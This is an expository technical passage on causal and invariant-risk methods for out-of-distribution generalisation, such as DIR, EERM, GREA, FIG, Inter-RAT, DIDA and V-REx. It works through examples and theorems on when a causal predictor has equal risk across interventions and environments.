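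All three columns contain the same rationales and labels, so a graph that is hard under every complement raises each column average by the same amount and does not affect the variance. This removes much of the sampling noise that affects V-REx, where each environment has its own examples. If the complement did not influence the joint prediction, the columns would be identical even in a very small batch. The batch's mix of classes still adds noise. Here, the whole variance of 0.041 arises because the batch has two houses, one cycle and no crane. With equal numbers of all three, every column would average 0.628 and the variance would be zero. Replacing a graph's usual base would still raise its loss from 0.133 to 0.875, but with shortcuts this symmetrical, only the mean would penalise them.

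The multiplication is meant to make the model learn more from examples that contradict the shortcut. Wu and colleagues explain that, for a house graph, a tree raises the joint probability of "house" and so reduces the loss, while a wheel lowers that probability and increases the loss. The numbers above only partly support this explanation. The derivative of the loss with respect to the house logit is −0.11 on the tree and −0.07 on the wheel. It is smaller in magnitude on the wheel, despite the higher loss, because the factor of 0.12 also shrinks the gradient. The wheel mainly affects the crane logit, where the derivative is 0.26. Swapping in a foreign base therefore mainly teaches the rationale branch to rule out the class which that base suggests. Once the crane logit is negative, the effect reverses, because a wheel makes it more negative than a tree would and lowers the joint probability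 of "crane".

### A swap of predictions

DIR computes the logits for each rationale and each complement once, and combines them afterwards, without rebuilding any graph. Taken literally, $do(S=s)$ would mean detaching a house from its tree, attaching it to a ladder and running the model on the result. For a batch of 64 graphs, rebuilding every combination this way would require 4,096 encodings, while DIR requires 128.

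Because of this saving, the edge scorer never receives a house on a ladder, so DIR does not test whether it would still select the house there. The rationale logits $a_j$ are also the same in every column. The rationale branch, which makes the predictions at test time, therefore has the same risk for every $s$ when taken alone, whatever it has selected. All of the variance enters through the factor $\sigma(b_i)$.

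The variance is zero whenever the complement classifier gives the same output for every graph. This is the desired outcome if the complements carry no information about the label. But the variance can also be zero because the classifier is poorly trained or because the encoder produces nearly identical vectors for all complements, and then it is no evidence that the rationale is right. Blocking the gradient keeps the objective from changing the complement classifier, but both branches share the encoder, so training can still affect the complement's output.

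More confident predictions also reduce the variance. If the rationale logits in the example grow from 3 to 12 with the same edges selected, the variance falls from 0.041 to 0.011. Wu and colleagues observed that the variance first rose during training and then fell almost to zero, while the share of correctly selected edges grew quickly in the first phase and slowly in the second. They interpret the first phase as learning what to select, and the second as learning to classify from it. The selected rationales changed little after the midpoint, which supports this interpretation. However, growing logits alone would produce the same rise and fall, since the variance in the example is zero at logits of 0, higher at 3 and lower again at 12. A variance near zero at the end of training is therefore weak evidence about the rationale.

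In GOOD's code, some information also crosses the cut between the rationale and its complement. The edge-scoring network passes information through the whole graph before the cut, and the encoder takes the resulting node vectors as input. A motif node near the base can therefore carry information about the base into the rationale, and exchanging complements does not remove it.

### Editors that maximise the variance

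Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, address a setting where there may be no other graphs to borrow from. They classify the nodes of a single large graph, such as papers in a citation network. Their method, explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM), creates $K$ altered copies of the graph with $K$ trainable editors. Each editor can add or delete edges up to a limit, and the labels stay as they were. The predictor minimises

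$$\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_K)+\beta\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,$$

where $L_k$ is its loss on copy $k$, while the editors try to maximise the variance. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the usual penalised objective with $\lambda=1/\beta$. Since adding or deleting an edge is a yes-or-no decision, ordinary gradients do not apply. The editors instead learn through REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely if it led to a high reward. The reward here is the variance.

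Such an adversary is useful because random interventions can miss a shortcut. In a balanced batch of motif graphs, the effects of the three bases on the risk cancel out, whereas an editor would search for changes that raise the predictor's risk in one copy and not in another. EERM also runs the whole model on each edited graph, so a change to the edges can affect every later step.

The drawback of EERM is that its editors can change edges that matter for the label, because it does not separate a causal part from the rest. Wu, Yan and colleagues motivate the method with an example in which a node's label is the average of a feature over the node and its neighbours, plus noise with variance 1. The ideal predictor computes the same average. Suppose the average covers four nodes, the feature has variance 1 and is independent across nodes, and an editor cuts off one neighbour. The label still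 depends on all four nodes, but the predictor averages only three, so its mean squared error rises from 1 to $1+\tfrac{1}{12}$. If another copy leaves this neighbourhood intact, the ideal predictor has unequal risks and is penalised for them. The limit on edits keeps such damage small, but training rewards the editors for causing it.

### Recombining representations

Several methods exchange complements as DIR does, but at an earlier stage of the computation. GREA, from *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (2022), calls the complement of a single graph an "environment". It trains on rationales with their complements removed and on rationales with complements from other graphs. To save time, GREA recombines vectors that the model has already computed, whereas DIR has to cut out the subgraphs and encode them again. If $h_C$ represents the rationale of one graph and $h_S$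 the complement of another, GREA predicts the label from the sum $h_C+h_S$.

Unlike DIR's rationale classifier, GREA's predictor therefore receives the foreign complement as part of its input. With a linear predictor, the complement's logits are added to those of the rationale, and the predicted probabilities stay the same only if the complement adds the same amount to every class. The training loss pushes the model towards meeting this condition.

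Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-grained Graph Rationalization* that one vector per subgraph is too coarse to represent how a rationale and a complement interact. Their method, FIG, scores nodes instead of edges and takes the $K$ highest-scoring nodes as the rationale. It joins the vectors of these nodes to those of the complement nodes from another graph in the batch and passes them all through a Transformer layer, where each node can use information from every other node. The loss combines the prediction error with the original complement, the prediction error with the other graph's complement, and a penalty on the attention between rationale and complement nodes.

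FIG trains this Transformer layer to increase the loss and the other components to reduce it, so, like EERM, it has an adversary. FIG's adversary changes how strongly the two parts interact, and the complements come from real graphs. Its objective has no variance term. A version that needs less computation first condenses each graph into eight "virtual nodes" and makes the exchange among those. Unlike DIR, FIG keeps the complement at test time and predicts from both the rationale and the graph's own complement, so the complement's remaining influence can still affect the answer.

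*GCIB* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of the two parts by defining the intervention as setting the representation of the causal part, written $do(Z^C=z)$. In each round of training, the method stores the representations of all rationales and complements, pairs each complement with a randomly drawn rationale, and takes the label from the graph that supplied the rationale. It computes the joint prediction as DIR does, by multiplying logits by a sigmoid.

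These are the same kinds of pairs that DIR creates. The average loss is the same whether a random pair counts as an intervention on the rationale or on the complement. A variance would depend on this choice, because it determines whether one averages over the rows or the columns of the loss table first, but GCIB has no variance term. Its loss consists of the error on the rationale alone, the error on the recombined pairs, and a term that limits how much information about the graph the rationale's representation retains. Du and colleagues found that removing any of the three reduced performance in all their comparisons.

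### Adjusting for a confounder in text

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, use the do-notation for a calculation that exchanges nothing. Their method, Inter-RAT, selects words from a text as the rationale. One of their tasks is to predict the criminal charge from a description of the case. Intentional homicide is more common in the data than manslaughter, so a model may choose it whenever the text mentions violence and death, and ignore the words that indicate negligence. They attribute such errors to a hidden common cause, the context, which influences both the text $X$ and the selected words $R$. If the context takes the values $c_1,c_2,\dots$, one can remove its influence by backdoor adjustment:

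$$P(R\mid do(X))=\sum_i P(R\mid X,c_i)\,P(c_i).$$

As with the motif graphs, the weights are overall frequencies. The context isn't observed, so Yue and colleagues use the set of labels instead, with one vector for each label and its frequency in the data as $P(c_i)$. They then move the sum inside the softmax to avoid a separate calculation for each context. This adds a term to each word's score, a mix of the label vectors weighted by their frequency and their similarity to the word. How well this removes the confounding depends on how well the labels represent the context.

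Inter-RAT makes a second adjustment, $P(Y\mid do(R))$, because it selects roughly a preset share of the words. If this share is larger than the true rationale, the extra words may be shortcuts. DIR's fixed $r$ carries the same risk. On beer reviews, the second adjustment made little difference when the share was small and helped more as it grew. Inter-RAT's chosen words also matched human annotations better than those of INVRAT, an earlier method that looks for rationales whose relation to the label is stable across environments. Averaged over three shares, Inter-RAT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 10.5 points higher for appearance, 14.0 for aroma and 1.4 for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). Inter-RAT produces a single adjusted prediction for each text, so it has no separate interventional risks whose variance it could penalise.

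### Graphs that change over time

DIDA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends DIR's approach to dynamic graphs, such as a network of co-authors that changes from year to year. It separates the patterns in each node's neighbourhood and past into invariant and variant ones. It then replaces the variant patterns with those from other nodes and times, and penalises the variance of the loss across these replacements.

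DIDA uses attention weights to pick out the invariant pattern and the opposite weights to pick out the variant one. *Boosting long-term forecasting performance for continuous-time dynamic graph networks via data augmentation* (2023) considers this too simple, and notes that DIDA needs a series of snapshots and does not work on graphs that change continuously. *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes DIDA as the only earlier method for dynamic graphs with an intervention mechanism, but objects that it does not model the environments that produce the variation. Its own method, EAGLE, models them explicitly. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adds that existing methods assume a fixed distribution for the part that shifts, which does not hold if the environment itself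 keeps changing. Exchanging past patterns has the same limitation, because it can only supply values that have already occurred.

### Interventions in the model and in the world

The methods differ in where they make a change, and therefore in how much of the model has to cope with it:

| Method | What it changes | Where the new values come from | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | The complement's factor in the prediction | Other graphs in the batch | Yes |
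| EERM | The edges of the input graph | Trained editors | Yes, and the editors maximise it |
| GREA | The complement's vector | Other graphs | None in Xu and colleagues' description |
| FIG | The vectors of the complement's nodes | Another graph in the batch | No |
| GCIB | Formally, the rationale's vector | Stored rationales from all training graphs | No |
| Inter-RAT | The scores of words, and the prediction from them | Label vectors and frequencies | No |
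| DIDA | Variant patterns around a node | Other nodes and times | Yes |

Only EERM produces a new input. None of the methods observes a new label, so they all differ from an intervention in the world. To find out whether a molecule's carbon structure changes its effect on a virus, a chemist could build the molecule with a different structure and test it. The methods that recombine graphs attach the old label to the new combination without a test. If a functional group blocks the virus only on certain carbon structures, some of these labels are wrong, and training still pushes the model to ignore the structure. Equal risks would then show that the model is insensitive to the exchange, even though the molecule's behaviour depends on the structure. The training data cannot reveal the mistake, because the labels were assigned on the assumption that the complement is irrelevant.

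Some spurious features cannot be exchanged between inputs. Wu and colleagues describe graphs that contain several motifs of one type, such as houses, where the label is the type and the spurious feature is whether the motifs connect in a line or a ring. Someone assembling these graphs could easily connect the same houses differently, but a model cannot cut out the arrangement as a set of edges and move it to another graph. Cutting a ring into two lines may also destroy part of the motifs. Wu and colleagues place such cases outside the scope of DIR.

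## When the causal predictor has equal risk under every intervention

Suppose that an intervention works perfectly and changes the base of each graph but nothing else. The variance penalty can still favour the causal predictor only if that predictor's own risk stays the same in every environment. This depends on where its errors come from. The causal predictor $f_Y$ uses all the information that $C$ carries about the label, so its remaining errors are due to noise in the label. Let $\nu(c)$, the noise level at $c$, be its expected loss on inputs with $C=c$:

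$$\nu(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_Y(c),Y)\mid C=c\big].$$

If a wrong answer costs 1, $\nu(c)$ is the share of these inputs whose label differs from the most common one. Under squared error it is the variance of $Y$ at $c$, and under cross-entropy it is the entropy of the label. As long as the mechanism producing $Y$ stays the same, $\nu(c)$ is the same in every environment, and averaging over the inputs gives

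$$R_e(f_Y)=\sum_c P_e(C=c)\,\nu(c).$$

The environment affects this risk only through the distribution of $C$. The difference between two environments is

$$R_1(f_Y)-R_2(f_Y)=\sum_c\big[P_1(C=c)-P_2(C=c)\big]\,\nu(c),$$

which is zero if $C$ has the same distribution in both, or if the noise level is the same for all $c$. The terms can also cancel by coincidence, but this becomes unlikely with many different environments.

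### Interventions on the non-causal part

Setting $S$ to a fixed value leaves the distribution of $C$ alone unless $S$ is a cause of $C$. Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues rests on this fact. If $S$ does not cause $C$, the causal predictor has the same risk under every $do(S=s)$, so its interventional variance is zero, and it also has the lowest average risk. They prove this for three cases. If the motif influences the choice of base, the intervention cuts that influence and leaves the motifs as they were. If motif and base are independent, there is no influence to cut. The third case is a common cause, for which they give the example of a hidden number between 0 and 1 that makes high-numbered bases more likely and high-numbered motifs less likely. Fixing the base cuts its link to the hidden number, while the motifs still follow that number as before. In all three cases

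$$P(C=c\mid do(S=s))=P(C=c),$$

so the risk formula gives the same value for every $s$, even if some motifs have much noisier labels than others. The theorem takes $C$ as given. It establishes that the causal predictor satisfies DIR's two requirements, but not that training will find $C$ or that every other predictor does worse.

The proof does not cover the case where $S$ causes $C$, for example because somebody chooses the base first and then a motif to suit it. Suppose that there are two labels, and that the causal predictor is wrong on 10% of the inputs with $C=0$ and 30% of those with $C=1$. Setting $S=0$ gives $C=1$ a probability of 0.2, and setting $S=1$ gives it a probability of 0.8. The risks are then

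$$0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.3=0.14\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.3=0.26,$$

with a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.0036. The causal predictor's penalised risk is $0.20+0.0036\lambda$. Now take a predictor that gives the same answers but reverses one in six at random whenever $S=0$. Its risk is 0.26 under both interventions, so it incurs no penalty, and it has the lower penalised risk once $\lambda$ exceeds about 17. (Reversing fewer answers already helps once $\lambda$ exceeds about 8.) The penalty therefore favours a predictor that uses $S$, the feature it was supposed to remove, and uses it only to make extra mistakes.

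If the noise level were 0.2 for both values of $C$, the causal predictor would have a risk of 0.2 under both interventions, even though intervening would still change the mix of inputs. The motif graphs have no label noise, so the causal predictor has zero risk under any intervention, even when the base influences the motif. The exception therefore matters for noisy real data but not for DIR's main synthetic test.

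DIR's exchange of complements differs from a true intervention. If the base had caused the motif, $do(S=s)$ would have changed the mix of motifs. The exchange instead pairs every complement with the same rationales, so the causal predictor has the same risk for every complement as long as the split into $C$ and $S$ is correct.

### Interventions on the causes

V-REx uses whatever environments the data come with, and these may differ in the distribution of $C$. For example, age may be a cause of the diagnosis, and one hospital may treat older patients than another. The causal predictor then has equal risk only if the noise level is the same at every value of $C$. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues therefore assume that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, that the environments correspond to interventions on the inputs, and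 that the model is *homoskedastic*, meaning that the lowest achievable expected loss is the same at every input.

Their more general theorem needs the third assumption. Its environments include $do(X=x)$ for every possible input $x$, and under each of these interventions, all the data have the same input. The risk of $f_Y$ is then the noise level at that input, so the risk is equal in all of these environments exactly when the noise is equal at every input. Krueger and colleagues mention that one could instead assume a fixed distribution of inputs, but they find this hard to motivate when the interventions act on the inputs.

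Homoskedasticity is more restrictive for some problems and losses than for others. It holds automatically in a regression with additive noise, $Y=f_Y(C)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $C$. It is more restrictive in classification. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, two inputs have the same noise level only if their label probabilities are equal or swapped, such as (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Colored MNIST meets this condition because a quarter of the labels are wrong regardless of the digit. A logistic model violates it because the probability of a label rises gradually from near 0 to near 1. With three labels, two inputs can have the same noise level under one loss and different levels under another. Label probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) both give an error rate of 0.2, but their entropies are 0.64 and 0.50.

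When some inputs are noisier than others, V-REx does not distinguish high risk caused by unavoidable noise from high risk caused by a model that has not yet learned enough. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere, as in the example with the reversed answers.

### Noise that changes with the environment

In the examples so far, noise varied with the input and was the same in every environment for a given input. Noise can also vary between environments at the same input, for instance if one hospital records diagnoses more carefully than another. Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two, since both go by the name heteroskedasticity. If $\nu_e(c)$ is the noise level at $c$ in environment $e$, the difference in the causal predictor's risk splits into two parts:

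$$R_1-R_2=\sum_c\big[P_1(c)-P_2(c)\big]\nu_1(c)+\sum_c P_2(c)\big[\nu_1(c)-\nu_2(c)\big].$$

Making the distribution of $C$ the same in both environments removes the first part but not the second. Interventions on $S$ within a single population also avoid the second part, because they do not change the label's noise. That noise can differ between environments collected in different places. Such a difference gives the causal rule risks of 10 and 20 in Arjovsky and colleagues' example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, although its coefficient is exactly right. V-REx did poorly on tasks of this kind.

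One way around this is to compare the gradients of the risks instead of the risks. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear predictors $\hat Y=\beta^\top X$ and two environments. The method looks for the coefficients $\beta^\star$ at which the two risks have the same gradient, and penalises the squared distance from $\beta^\star$, with more weight on directions in which the features differ more between the environments. With no penalty, it is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, and as the penalty grows, the solution approaches $\beta^\star$.

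They prove that $\beta^\star$ is the causal coefficient vector if the environments differ in all directions of the feature space and two other conditions hold. First, the average of $Y$ given its causes must be the same linear function in every environment. Second, the average product of each feature with the residual $r$, the error of the causal rule, must be the same in every environment. The second condition makes the risk gradients at the causal coefficients match, because each equals $-2\,\mathbb{E}[Xr]$. The variance of $r$ may differ between environments. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with $X_1$ as the only feature, the two environments have unequal risks, but the gradient at the causal rule is zero in both, and $\beta^\star$ is the correct coefficient of 1.

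Adding the effect $X_2$ as a feature changes the answer completely. The equations for $\beta^\star$ become

$$\beta_1+\beta_2=1,\qquad \beta_1+2\beta_2=2,$$

so $\beta^\star=(0,1)$, which predicts the label from its effect alone. The condition on the residual fails because $\mathbb{E}[X_2r]$ equals the variance of the noise in $Y$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The same happens for any effect of the form $X_2=bY+\text{noise}$, where the added noise is independent of the rest. Its average product with the residual is $b$ times the causal predictor's risk, so the products match only if the risks do. Comparing gradients is therefore a real relaxation when all the features are causes of the label or precede it. For a feature that is such an effect of the label, it leads back to the requirement of equal risk.

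### Splitting the input into two parts

DIR also needs the input to consist of two separate parts, one causal and one not. Graphs whose spurious feature is the arrangement of their motifs in a line or a ring do not meet this requirement. Wu and colleagues describe such a graph as a general function of $C$ and $S$ rather than a simple union of the two. The equal-risk condition can still hold for these graphs, because a predictor that recognised houses in any arrangement would have the same risk for lines and rings.

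To keep the two parts from being confused, they also assume that if $S$ as a whole is independent of the label given $C$, then so is every piece of $S$. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it excludes nothing. They need the stronger condition that they attach to it for graphs, that the complement does not contain another copy of the causal subgraph. If the causal motif were a square, for instance, a complement containing a ladder would violate this condition, because a ladder is a row of squares. A model that selected a square could then have taken it from either part.

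### When the causal part leaves something unexplained

DIR's remaining assumption is that $Y$ is independent of $S$ given $C$, so that the base adds no information for someone who already knows the motif. Whether this holds depends on how the graphs arise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, describe two models. In both, the label depends on $C$, the graph combines $C$ and $S$, and the environment $E$ influences $S$ but not $C$. They differ in what else influences $S$:

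| Model | Label | Non-causal part | Is $Y$ independent of $S$ given $C$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | $Y=f(C)$ + noise | $S=g(C,E)$ | Yes |
| Partially informative | $Y=f(C)$ + noise | $S=g(Y,E)$ | No, if the label is noisy |

Without label noise, a base that follows the label also follows the motif, so the distinction makes no difference to the independence. With noise, $S$ can reveal whether the label was flipped. Colored MNIST fits the partially informative model because the colour depends on the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. In the environment where colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images, shape and colour indicate different labels for 30% of the images, and the recorded label matches the colour in three quarters of those.

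In this model, the causal predictor still has equal risk under every true intervention on $S$. Painting every digit green, or every digit red, cuts the link from label to colour but changes neither the digits nor their labels, so a model that uses only shape is still wrong on 25% of the images. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the independence of $Y$ and $S$ given $C$ in the original data, but for equal risk it is enough that $S$ causes neither $C$ nor $Y$. In both of Chen and colleagues' models, the environment also does not change the distribution of $C$. The causal predictor therefore has equal risk in the original environments too, and a penalty like V-REx's would not need homoskedasticity there.

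Chen and colleagues nevertheless list DIR as supporting only the fully informative model, and without a guarantee even there. Since the causal predictor's risk is equal in both models, the difficulty must lie in finding $C$. If $S$ holds additional information about the label, a model that has not yet learned the split can predict the label better by including $S$ in the rationale.

### Hidden causes

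The inputs may also lack some of the label's causes. A hidden cause that is unrelated to the observed ones acts as additional noise, and the risk formula still applies if the hidden cause's distribution does not change. However, the size of this noise can depend on the observed causes. For example, if $Y=C\cdot H$, where the hidden $H$ has mean 1 and variance 1, the best prediction from $C$ is $C$ itself, with mean squared error $c^2$ at $C=c$. An intervention that makes large values of $C$ more common then raises the causal predictor's risk.

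*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) examines hidden variables in other positions. If a hidden variable lies on the path from an observed cause to the label, one can leave it out and treat the observed variable as a direct cause. The paper proves that the distribution of the label given this enlarged set of causes stays the same across environments, as long as no environment intervenes on the hidden variable and the hidden variable does not also confound the observed causes with the label.

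A hidden variable that influences both an observed cause and the label is more troublesome. Suppose that

$$X=H+N,\qquad Y=X+H+\varepsilon,$$

with independent terms, where $H$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1, and $N$ has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. The rule $\hat Y=X$, which has the correct causal coefficient, has a mean squared error of 2 in both environments. The best regression on $X$ has a coefficient of 1.5 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second, because $X$ also carries information about $H$, and its errors are 1.5 and 1.75. The rule with equal risk thus differs from the best predictor, and ordinary regression does not find it in either environment. Berarducci and colleagues show that the causal coefficients keep equal risk in all linear models of this type, provided that the environments only add independent shifts to the features. They note that the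 property does not carry over to their more general setting.

Borriero and colleagues call this situation *weak invariance*. The equation for the label and the distribution of its noise stay the same, but the noise may correlate with the observed causes. They show that weak invariance holds in models where the hidden common cause acts additively on the label. To find the causes, they try subsets of the features and test whether the covariance of the residuals is the same in every environment. With a single label, this covariance is the mean squared error, so they are testing for equal risk. The test requires Gaussian noise with constant covariance, which is another form of homoskedasticity.

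If there is confounding, their method also requires instrumental variables, which affect an observed cause but influence the label only through it. In simulations with 1,000 observations and two hidden confounders, the version with instruments found the correct set of causes in 92% of 50 runs, while the version that ignored confounding did so in 18%. They also applied both versions to measurements of signalling molecules in cells, with the proteins P38 and Erk as labels. The version that ignored confounding selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as causes. When they hid Jnk, PKC and Akt no longer passed the test, but both passed again when four other molecules were used as instruments. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because they chose the instruments using an existing map of the network, and passing the test means only that they detected no difference between the two environments.

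### Changes to the label's own mechanism

Every result so far assumes that no environment changes how the label depends on its causes. If one does, the causal relation is no longer stable, and a penalty for instability may favour other features. Berarducci and colleagues give a simulated example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and a hidden variable influences both $X_1$ and $Y$. The second environment shifts all three observed variables, including the label. As the penalty grows, the coefficients approach $(0.44,-0.92)$ rather than the causal coefficients $(1,0)$. $X_2$ receives a large weight because the shift in $Y$ affects it but not $X_1$.

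Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use such an effect deliberately. They allow the label's mechanism to change in every environment, and require instead that some effects of the label keep theirs. Suppose that there are two labels and that $X_2$ depends on the label and on $X_1$. Let $g_y(x)$ be the average of $X_2$ when the label is $y$ and $X_1=x$. In any environment,

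$$\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x]=g_1(x)\,P(Y=1\mid X_1=x)+g_2(x)\,P(Y=2\mid X_1=x),$$

and since the two probabilities add up to 1,

$$P(Y=1\mid X_1=x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x]-g_2(x)}{g_1(x)-g_2(x)}.$$

The labelled training data supply $g_1$ and $g_2$, which are the same in every environment. The average of $X_2$ comes from the new environment and requires no labels. Suppose that at some value of $X_1$, $X_2$ averages 5 for the first label and 1 for the second. If $X_2$ averages 2 at that value in the new environment, the first label has probability 0.25 there.

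A hidden cause of the label does no harm here unless it also influences $X_2$, but the features used as $X_1$ must include all other causes of $X_2$ and no effects of the label. With $L$ possible labels, the method needs $L-1$ effects with unchanged mechanisms, although Goddard and Xiang propose a version that works with one effect if the label probabilities follow a logistic model. The estimate is sensitive to measurement error when the effect barely depends on the label. If $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ differ by only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the measured average changes the estimated probability by 0.5.

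The method searches for the combination of features that minimises estimated test error plus a penalty on differences between training environments. This penalty applies to the average residual of the effects, so the classifier's risk may differ between environments. Unlike V-REx, the method needs unlabelled data from the environment where it will make predictions, and the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of features.

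## When equal risk leaves only the causal predictor

Even when the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, other predictors may too. Suppose that $X$ causes the label and the label causes $Z$:

$$X=N_X,\qquad Y=X+N_Y,\qquad Z=Y+N_Z,$$

where the three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model predicts $\hat Y=aX+bZ$ under squared loss, so the causal predictor is $(a,b)=(1,0)$. The first environment is the observational data, meaning the data without any intervention, and the second is $do(Z=0)$. The risks are

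$$R_{\text{obs}}=(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2+b^2,\qquad R_{do(Z=z)}=(1-a)^2+1+b^2z^2 .$$

| Predictor | Observational | $do(Z=0)$ | $do(Z=1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the first two environments, (0.8, 0.4) | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Causal, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spurious, (1, 2/3) | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |

With the first two environments, requiring exactly equal risks rules out the ERM solution but not the spurious predictor. The causal and spurious predictors also have the same mean risk, which is lower than that of any other predictor with equal risks. They tie because $b$ does not affect the prediction when $Z$ is 0. In the observational data, the best weight on $Z$ for $a=1$ is 1/3, and weights of 0 and 2/3 are equally far from it.

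A finite penalty leaves the same ambiguity. For any $\lambda$ above 3, the penalised objective has two equally good minima, both with $a=1$. At $\lambda=40$, the minima are at $b\approx0.013$ and $b\approx0.654$. Gradient descent with small steps from the ERM solution converges to the second.

A third environment, $do(Z=1)$, rules out the spurious predictor, which has a risk of 1.44 there. It is needed only because the first intervention set $Z$ to 0. For any other $z$, the causal predictor is the only one with a risk as low as 1 under $do(Z=z)$, so the observational data and that single intervention would have been enough to select it.

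### Three interventions on each feature

Theorem 1 of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* applies to any linear model in which the environments include three different do-interventions on each feature. A linear predictor with equal mean squared error in all the environments must then have the causal coefficients. With $p$ features, the condition requires $3p$ interventions.

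To prove this, let $Y=\sum_i\gamma_iX_i+\varepsilon$ be the label's equation and $\hat Y=\sum_i\beta_iX_i$ the predictor. With $d_i=\gamma_i-\beta_i$, the prediction error is $\sum_i d_iX_i+\varepsilon$. Suppose that some $d_i$ are not zero. Among the features concerned, choose the one that comes last in the causal order, $X_j$. It has no effect on the others, so setting it to $x$ changes only its own term in the error. If $W$ stands for all the other terms, the risk is

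$$R_{do(X_j=x)}=d_j^2x^2+2d_jx\,\mathbb{E}[W]+\mathbb{E}[W^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $x$ with a positive leading coefficient, so it takes any value at most twice. Three different values of $x$ therefore cannot all give the same risk. This contradicts the assumption, so every $d_i$ must be zero. Krueger and colleagues compare each intervention with the observational data, but comparing the three interventions with one another is enough.

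Equal risk under two interventions may not single out the causal predictor, because a quadratic can take the same value at two points. In the example, every predictor has the same risk under $do(Z=1)$ as under $do(Z=-1)$.

The theorem also requires interventions on every feature, including effects of the label. If we intervene only on $X$, the risk is $(1-a-b)^2x^2+(1-b)^2+b^2$, which is equal across interventions exactly when $a+b=1$. Of the predictors that satisfy this, $(0.5,0.5)$ has the lowest risk, 0.5, and it is the same non-causal average of cause and effect as in the first section.

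### Interventions on the whole input

Theorem 2 doesn't assume linearity but requires many more environments. It allows any intervention on the inputs, including $do(X=x)$ for every possible input $x$, and the predictor outputs a probability distribution over labels. The loss must be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction. Cross-entropy has this property, but the error rate doesn't, since it treats a 60% and a 90% probability for the same label alike.

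If the noise level is the same at every input, $f_Y$ has equal risk in all these environments (see the previous section). Any other predictor $g$ differs from $f_Y$ at some input $x$. Under $do(X=x)$ every example has this input, so $g$ has a higher risk than $f_Y$ in that environment. If $g$ also has equal risk in all the environments, its risk is higher than that of $f_Y$ by the same amount in each.

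The last step relies on choosing the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks. With two labels, a model that gives each label a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.69 at every input, so its risks are equal too. Theorem 1 does not need this second criterion.

Because the set of environments is infinite, Krueger and colleagues present Theorem 2 only as insight into how equal risk relates to causality. They note that ERM would not generally find the causal predictor even with data from all of them, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment. If nearly all the data came from the two Colored MNIST training environments, ERM would still use colour.

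The result of Bing and colleagues described earlier has almost the same proof, but its criterion is the lowest worst-case risk under squared loss. Equal noise gives the causal predictor equal risks in the V-REx theorem, whereas in the worst-case result it makes the causal predictor the only optimum. If the noise variance were 4 at one input and 1 at another, a predictor that was wrong only at the second input, by 1, would have a risk of 2 there. Its worst-case risk would still be 4, the same as the causal predictor's.

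Bing and colleagues also consider a model that receives the causes only indirectly, for example as an image. The composite function from image to prediction is still unique on the images that can occur, but the representation inside it is not. A model can encode the causes in any invertible way and undo the encoding in its last layer. Requiring the last layer to be linear barely helps. If $Y=U_1+\varepsilon$ does not involve a second variable $U_2$, a representation could store $U_1$ and $U_2+U_1^3$, and the label would still be a linear function of it. Robust prediction needs only the composite function, so this is a problem only when the goal is to recover the causal variables from the model.

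### DIR's uniqueness theorem

For DIR, Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues shows that $f_Y$ has zero interventional variance and the lowest mean risk. Their Theorem 2 shows that $f_Y$ is the only function that satisfies DIR's principle if the loss is strict and exactly one non-trivial subset of the input can serve as $C$.

The proof supposes that another function $f'$ also satisfies the principle. The two functions must then differ on some graph with causal part $c$ and label $y$, and Wu and colleagues conclude that

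$$\ell(f'(c),y)>\ell(f_Y(c),y).$$

Since the variance for $f'$ cannot be below zero, they infer that $f'$ has a higher penalised objective.

The inequality can fail if labels are noisy. Suppose there are two labels and a quarter of the recorded labels are wrong, so $f_Y$ gives the usual label a probability of 0.75. On a graph with a wrong label, its cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.25=1.39$, while a model that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Comparing losses at a single data point therefore doesn't show which model has the lower risk.

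The argument works with expected losses. The loss averaged over the possible labels at $c$ is 0.56 for $f_Y$ and 0.69 for the constant guess. Under a strictly proper loss, $f_Y$ has the lowest expected loss at every $c$, and any function that differs from it on a set of graphs with positive probability has a higher mean risk.

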